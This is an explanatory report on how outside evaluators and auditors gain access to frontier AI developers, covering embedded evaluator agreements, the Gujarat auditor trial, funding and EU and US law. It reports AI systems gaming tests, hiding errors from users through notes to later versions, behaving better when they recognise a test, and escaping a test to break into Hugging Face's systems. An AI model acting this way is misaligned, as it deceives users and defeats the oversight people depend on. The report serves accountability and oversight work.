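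Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, avoids the problem by testing models instead of reading policies. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, compares models from leading Chinese and Western developers on the same scale. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. It tests both what a model can do and how safely it behaves, so a capable model with weak safeguards gets a poor rating. Chinese developers may be more willing to listen to a Chinese organisation than to a foreign critic. But the platform relies largely on public tests, which developers can train their models to pass, and Concordia would probably find it hard to publish anything that embarrassed the Chinese government.

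Many Chinese developers release their models openly, which is a great advantage for testing. Anyone can download the model, run millions of questions without risking an account ban, and see how easily further training removes its safeguards. However, nobody can count the copies or watch what people do with them, and the developer can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Developers that release models openly may also disclose little about how they made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 on the transparency index.

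Models that companies keep for themselves are much harder to monitor. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and did not release a public version, with more safeguards, until June 2026. Until then, most outside researchers could not test the model that worried people most and had to rely on the company's own account, its employees, or evaluators it chose to let in.

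Military projects keep both the model and its use secret. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for military work in 2026, but the institute can grade only published policies and press reports. It describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was questioned about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. Monitoring a developer can't reveal military uses that the developer doesn't know about.

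Smaller firms escape scrutiny mainly because monitors lack the time to assess them. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and the transparency index 13. Large firms can escape it too. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in the transparency index and received no score. Epoch estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a possible range of 30% to 79%, and it gives priority to the biggest sites. A data centre with 50 MW of IT power is near the lower limit of what analysts can easily recognise from above. With the same chips as Abilene and the same 40% efficiency, it could train a model that passes California's frontier threshold in about 24 days.

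## 2023–2026: outside evaluators enter AI companies

Anyone who wants to see more of an AI model than its public version needs the developer's permission. In 2023, outside evaluators who got permission usually had a short time with an early copy of a model. By the autumn of 2026, six outside evaluators had desks and company computers at Anthropic, though both Anthropic and OpenAI kept considerable control over what evaluators could see and publish.

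### Tests just before release

OpenAI let several outside groups test early versions of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. One of them, ARC Evals, examined whether the model could gain money and computing power, copy itself and resist a shutdown. The versions it tested could not do this. But ARC Evals had not tested the final version or trained the model further for the task, and said it would need to do both to judge the released model reliably.

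ARC Evals later became an independent non-profit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which cautioned against treating this work as an audit. It said it had tried out informal procedures with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which gave it some non-public access and free computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangement to continue. It also rejected the idea that it oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public of anything alarming.

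An Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet perform a proper audit, but someone at METR thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own limits. Both were probably right, since evaluators can hardly learn to audit a company without access to it.

Time was also short. Some outside testers had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, while others had less than a week or no access. In April 2025 METR complained that it had spent relatively little time testing OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. METR warned that testing capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

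OpenAI widened the range of tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It arranged for outsiders to assess how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how much it could help with hacking and laboratory biology.

Evaluators who got more access were not always freer to publish. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR test a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and read the model's unedited reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR was right to disclose this, though readers still couldn't know what, if anything, OpenAI had changed.

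### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Most of these tests took place after training and shortly before release. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* notes that this leaves too little time to detect misaligned behaviour, which departs from what the developer intended, or to watch how a company uses the model internally. By the time of testing, the company's staff may have been using the model for some time, perhaps as an agent that runs code on internal systems, and a test can't undo what the agent has already done there.

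A finished model also lacks a record of what its training rewarded. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Evaluators with the training records can look for when such behaviour started and which rewards encouraged it, while those with only the finished model depend on the behaviour appearing in a test.

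It may not appear, because some models can tell when they are in a test and behave better. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, calls this "evaluation awareness". Suppose that a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them. Its failure rate in tests is

0.01 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal no failure at all is then 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. If the model never recognised a test, the chance would be less than 0.01%. Running more tests would help only as long as the model failed to recognise some of them. Records of ordinary work inside the company suffer less from this problem, because nobody staged the work as a test.

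UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing a model at intervals throughout its life, such as when it overtakes the best earlier models during training or when its developer connects it to new tools.

Developers are reluctant to show outsiders their training runs because competitors want that information. Apollo Research argues that an outside reviewer can solve this by examining the sensitive material and publishing only the conclusion. Specialists who work for several developers could also gain more experience with deceptive models than any one company's staff. Apollo would gain business if this became normal practice, but the argument is reasonable. Its main weakness is that readers must trust the reviewer almost as much as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

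### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 METR began to review a company's safety arguments as well as its models. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of "sabotage", by which it meant autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used redacted and unredacted drafts supplied by Anthropic, as well as other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff.

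METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Much of this work was therefore closer to an informed second opinion than to verification.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March and covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read an unredacted text. It thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. METR also checked the public version's redactions against stated criteria, which gave readers an opinion from someone who had seen the missing passages. Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, and METR (2026) published its reviews of both the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how its assessment had changed.

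METR's review in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development in any field. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen redacted passages and a draft internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

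METR claimed only that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk to be low, not that it was high. Even so, a private monitor had used a company's confidential documents to find its safety argument inadequate, and had published that finding with the company's cooperation. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text and said it would publish another review if the changes affected its opinion.

Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

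METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, without waiting for product launches, so it could cover models that no customer had used. But participants had the power to approve disclosures, so a company could withhold an awkward fact and still get credit for taking part. Some of the evidence came from an exercise in which evaluators tested a company's defences from the inside. METR lists a three-week stay at Anthropic among its work.

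### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

The evaluators worked at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The article does not mention who paid for the work.

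The investigators had records of what the agents did, but far too many to read. Suppose there had been 100,000 records and each of the three investigators could read 300 carefully in a day. In six days they would have read 5,400, or about 5%. If only five of the 100,000 records contained the crucial evidence, a random sample of 5,400 would include at least one of them about 24% of the time.

They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools need evaluation themselves. An agent that searches the records may also share blind spots with the agents under investigation,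 especially if both use similar models.

Greenblatt also admitted that investigators lack good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve. The team could be fairly confident about events that left a clear record, but less confident about why the agents had acted as they did or whether it had missed something serious. Mother Jones calls the investigation incomplete, which is fair, though it bases the criticism largely on what the investigators themselves disclosed.

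METR and Redwood also each had a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to assess its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building, conditions that resemble managed access at a chemical plant.

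The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked this.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to non-public information. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised his company would do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

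Agreeing on contracts was harder than agreeing on the principle of outside evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The danger was real. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed it systematically. But information that a company regards as valuable may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

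On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, quick publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and OpenAI followed on 16 November. In the table, a dash means that public accounts give no detail on that point.

| Company and evaluator | Staff and duration | Systems visible | Contact with employees | Payment | Redaction rights | Freedom to describe limits | Dispute procedure |
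|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people | Internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Much as between colleagues | – | Narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto | May publicly criticise redactions | – |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | – | Material on chemical and biological weapons risks | – | – | Anthropic must approve publication | – | – |
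| Anthropic: Accenture | – | Models during training (planned) | Direct (planned) | No fee announced; both plan to invest in the work | Weaker publication rights than METR's | – | – |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Agreed models, training data, code and test results | Approved staff only | – | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | May explain redactions and unanswered questions | OpenAI's general protocol |
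| OpenAI: Goodfire | – | Internal workings of models in training | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | – | Confidential information | – | OpenAI's general protocol |
| OpenAI: METR | – | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | – | – | Confidential information | – | OpenAI's general protocol |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Approved researchers only | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Non-public information; no results on unreleased models | May report refused requests and the effect of redactions | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

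### What METR can do at Anthropic

METR's six evaluators have the widest access of any in the table. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The company withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that an information barrier inside METR prevents even colleagues on other Anthropic projects from seeing the six evaluators' material.

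Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's wording on both points.

The right to criticise redactions is worth more than it may seem. Suppose that one assessment in ten finds a serious problem and that the company redacts half of those problems as confidential. If evaluators must keep quiet about redactions, the chance that a clean-looking report conceals a serious problem is

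(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

Now suppose that evaluators can warn readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. They do so whenever a serious problem has been redacted, and also in 5% of reports where they found no serious problem. If a report shows no serious problem and has no warning, the evaluators found none. If it has a warning, there is about a 53% chance that they found a serious problem and it was redacted. Readers can therefore learn a great deal without seeing any confidential information, but only if evaluators are willing to displease the company that gave them access.

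Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers of access. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.

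In September Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards as an embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quoted Anthropic as saying that such specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", though details were still being worked out. Both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work. By mid-October, however, only METR had reached the highest tier. Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so it has more reason than a non-profit to stay on good terms with a big developer.

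Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Banks cannot choose or remove their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and admitted it voluntarily. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised another difference in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, and predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the flow of internal documents.

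Six people can't read everything, as Krell says, but they don't need to if they can choose what to examine and the company can't predict their choice. Chemical inspectors do this by picking rooms at random. The risk is that a small team will rely on the documents employees hand to it, which would in practice let Anthropic choose the sample.

### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names its four assessors and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and conversations with employees. The company linked the work to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for independent assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California had just sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that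 showed a loss of control.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to look for signs that models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

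OpenAI has agreed not to hide information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. It can still withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and Apollo has to stay within agreed models, claims and periods. "Intellectual property" could cover a large part of a training system, so Apollo's right to name the questions it couldn't assess is an important safeguard.

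Apollo's terms for talking to OpenAI employees are stricter than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone OpenAI has not selected approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

If an approved engineer tells Apollo that staff skipped an important test, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent evidence, such as a test log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of a mistaken remark, but it also makes it harder for an employee to expose something that left no record and that OpenAI would rather not admit.

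Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will assess the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and manipulation in its models. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with unedited reasoning and many transcripts of earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

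Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because such models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI's critics won't be able to read them. A clean public report from Transluce will therefore be evidence only about released models.

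METR's agreement was less settled than the other three. OpenAI said it intended to conduct two assessments. The first would examine misaligned behaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. The second would further test OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides had reached only a preliminary agreement on it.

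Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training, and plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI recently wanted to buy is an odd choice to oversee OpenAI independently. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, and it is easier to judge fairly as a consultant than as an auditor.

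### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's first agreements did not give evaluators the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. The best evidence is Transluce's statement that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, since Transluce had no obvious reason to belittle its own project. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

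In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages would help an evaluator because staff may tell one another about doubts that never reach a formal safety document. They would also contain a lot of private and commercial information unrelated to safety. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to open all of it, but it could let evaluators search agreed channels.

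Mother Jones objected that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what its assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. Different terms may be reasonable, since the assessors are answering different questions, but they make the results hard to compare. A company that negotiates with four evaluators separately can also learn which restrictions each will accept.

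OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and it had a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were checking.

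This is a fair defence of a pilot scheme, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. But it doesn't show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise, which was for access like an employee's, not just a first step towards it. Anthropic had also shown a month earlier that a developer could give evaluators much wider access without waiting for an agreed standard. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of the pledge.

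### Three dismissals in October

In October, while OpenAI was still working on these agreements, it dismissed three safety employees. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When the company announced its assessors, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

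Boise State Public Radio reports the three researchers' concerns but gives neither side's reason for the dismissals. OpenAI defended the programme in a statement to the broadcaster and said it intended to extend the programme. The timing therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI dismissed anyone for supporting outside scrutiny. Korbak knew the company well, but as a dismissed employee he also has a grievance, so his view of its motives calls for some caution. His description of the access is easier to accept because the assessors' published terms largely support it.

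Korbak's departure may have made outside scrutiny harder, because evaluators who have only a few days on site rely on an insider who knows which records exist and where to find them.

### Waiting for the first reports

None of the autumn agreements appears to have produced a public report by early December 2026. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, but its review of the August report was still under way in October. Transluce's six weeks began in December and will end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Apollo plans one report on the incentives created by training and another on tests, internal use and detection. Its four months, counted from the announcement, will end in mid-March at the earliest.

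## 2013–2026: who pays private auditors, and who can compel access

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the evaluators they admitted in the autumn of 2026, and neither company has to invite them back. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient, even if the company doesn't pay for the evaluation. This can lead to auditor capture, in which an auditor loses its independence because it depends on the party it audits. The best experimental evidence on capture comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

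### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases. The state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but a plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while taking and testing the samples properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors probably weren't taking the samples.

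*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial the researchers ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

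The re-checks made repeated cheating risky. If an auditor invented the results of ten visits, and each visit had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that the colleges would re-check at least one was

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them, so the incentives were evidently a bigger problem than the auditors.

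The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. They also tested more frequent government inspections. Their separate report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results for plants that inspectors visited about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited more of these plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from punishment.

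### What would work for AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but one lesson probably applies to AI. Barring dishonest auditors and rotating the rest may achieve little while companies choose and pay their auditors.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be much harder. Two engineers who measure sulphur dioxide in the same chimney should get nearly the same answer, which can be compared with a legal limit. AI evaluators may use different tests for deception and disagree in good faith, and there is no agreed limit to compare their results with. If their pay depended on matching each other, an evaluator who found a new problem might lose money for it.

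Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the trial's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that all the specialist evaluators of frontier AI, including government institutes, together employ only a few hundred people full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, so a random draw could assign biologists to look for hidden reasoning. A regulator could hold a separate draw for each speciality, but some would have only one or two candidates.

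Re-checking is easier to adopt because it doesn't require agreement on what score is safe. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, which would catch invented or careless results. Both teams would still need the company to give them access.

Honest reports also worked in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An AI company that receives an honest but unwelcome report may face much weaker consequences.

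### Four levels of assurance

"Frontier AI Auditing", published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes that audits of AI companies cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work from the proposal, though they were not writing on behalf of their employers.

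The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, because a correct audit of one model can still be misleading. For example, a company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a less restricted internal version with access to far more systems. It may also loosen a filter or connect a new tool soon after the audit, so under the proposal an audit's conclusions would lapse when the conditions behind them change.

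The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
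| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

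Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and they suggest it could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because at the lower two levels auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, since its evaluators have wide access but can't demand to see everything.

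The proposal has several safeguards for independence. An auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company. Others on the team could own shares if they disclosed them, since a complete ban would exclude many of the field's experts. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and people moving between an auditor and an AI company would have to wait before working on that company's audits. If a company withheld information without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

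An auditor would also avoid depending on any one client. Other industries often consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its income from each, and would need at least 11 to bring each client's share below 10%. The Future of Life Institute found only nine companies to grade in 2026. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, though an auditor could also stay under the existing limits by finding clients outside frontier AI.

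### Company money and donor money

When the audited company pays, the money for audits grows with the industry. A rough calculation shows the danger. Suppose that an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client from 10% to 40%, it would cost the auditor

(0.4 − 0.1) × $5 million = $1.5 million

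on average, which is more than a year's fee. The auditor doesn't have to be corrupt for this to matter, because it may simply give the client the benefit of every doubt.

METR avoids this by relying on donors. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of philanthropists provided about $38 million for METR and RAND, an American research institute, to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost estimate, although METR also intends to spend it on research and investigating incidents.

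In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR, which she founded, had not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. It accepted some donations from their employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and required these donations to make up less than half its funding. METR seems to have tightened this rule, since its donation page now excludes gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Companies still give METR free access to models, which it uses for research as well as evaluations, so a company that has never paid METR could still hurt it by cutting off that access.

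Donors can also withdraw, and a few of them fund much of the field. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in October 2026. In March the same donor gave $2.74 million for Epoch's public data centre tracker. Coefficient's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Replacing a company's money with a donor's therefore doesn't remove every conflict of interest, though nothing suggests that Moskovitz's investment has affected Epoch's estimates.

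### A levy, an insurer or the state

A levy on AI companies could fund a pool like the one in Gujarat. If the industry's yearly revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough for 20 audits at $5 million each. A pool would be of limited use if companies still chose their auditors, because auditors would keep competing to please them. The Gujarat scheme both paid auditors centrally and assigned them at random.

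Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers pay auditors, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This should work well for moderate losses such as data breaches, but less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer pays no more than the policy's limit however many people are harmed. The paper doesn't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but it calls for progress on them by the end of 2026.

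State evaluators don't depend on clients for income. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it considerably larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. But no British law requires AI developers to give it access. A government may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, or fear that a critical report will drive them abroad.

### What European law can compel

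The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they cannot find qualified ones. Few such evaluators are available, so this exception could excuse many signatories.

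Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI choose their own evaluators and report on their models to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see much less than officials do. Signing is voluntary, and by January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

The AI Act also gives officials direct powers over companies that have not signed. If a company's answers are inadequate, or the AI Office has reason to suspect a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access, including to source code, even if the developer objects. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

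The EU goes further with social media and search. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the platform consulting on the same subject in the previous year, or audited it for more than ten years. The platform must send the report to the Commission and publish it within three months, though it can remove confidential information from the published version. A platform that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

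This shows that a law can require a company to give private auditors access without creating a public inspectorate. But the platforms still choose and pay their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new frontier model, but it doesn't require an outside audit. A company that used no outsiders can comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

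New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Although these laws give officials more information, they don't entitle private evaluators to enter a company.

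Two California proposals dealt with auditors more directly. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and withdraw approval from careless certifiers. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer could use its certificate as part of its defence if someone sued over an injury. This would encourage companies to invite scrutiny, but they would naturally prefer the most lenient certifier that a court would take seriously. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify a bad auditor, though enrolment doesn't show competence.

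### A voluntary accord and a federal bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine.

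Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a stronger plan, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments according to the developer's size. The government would license competing private verification organisations and could revoke their licences. A verifier would have to decide whether a company's precautions kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

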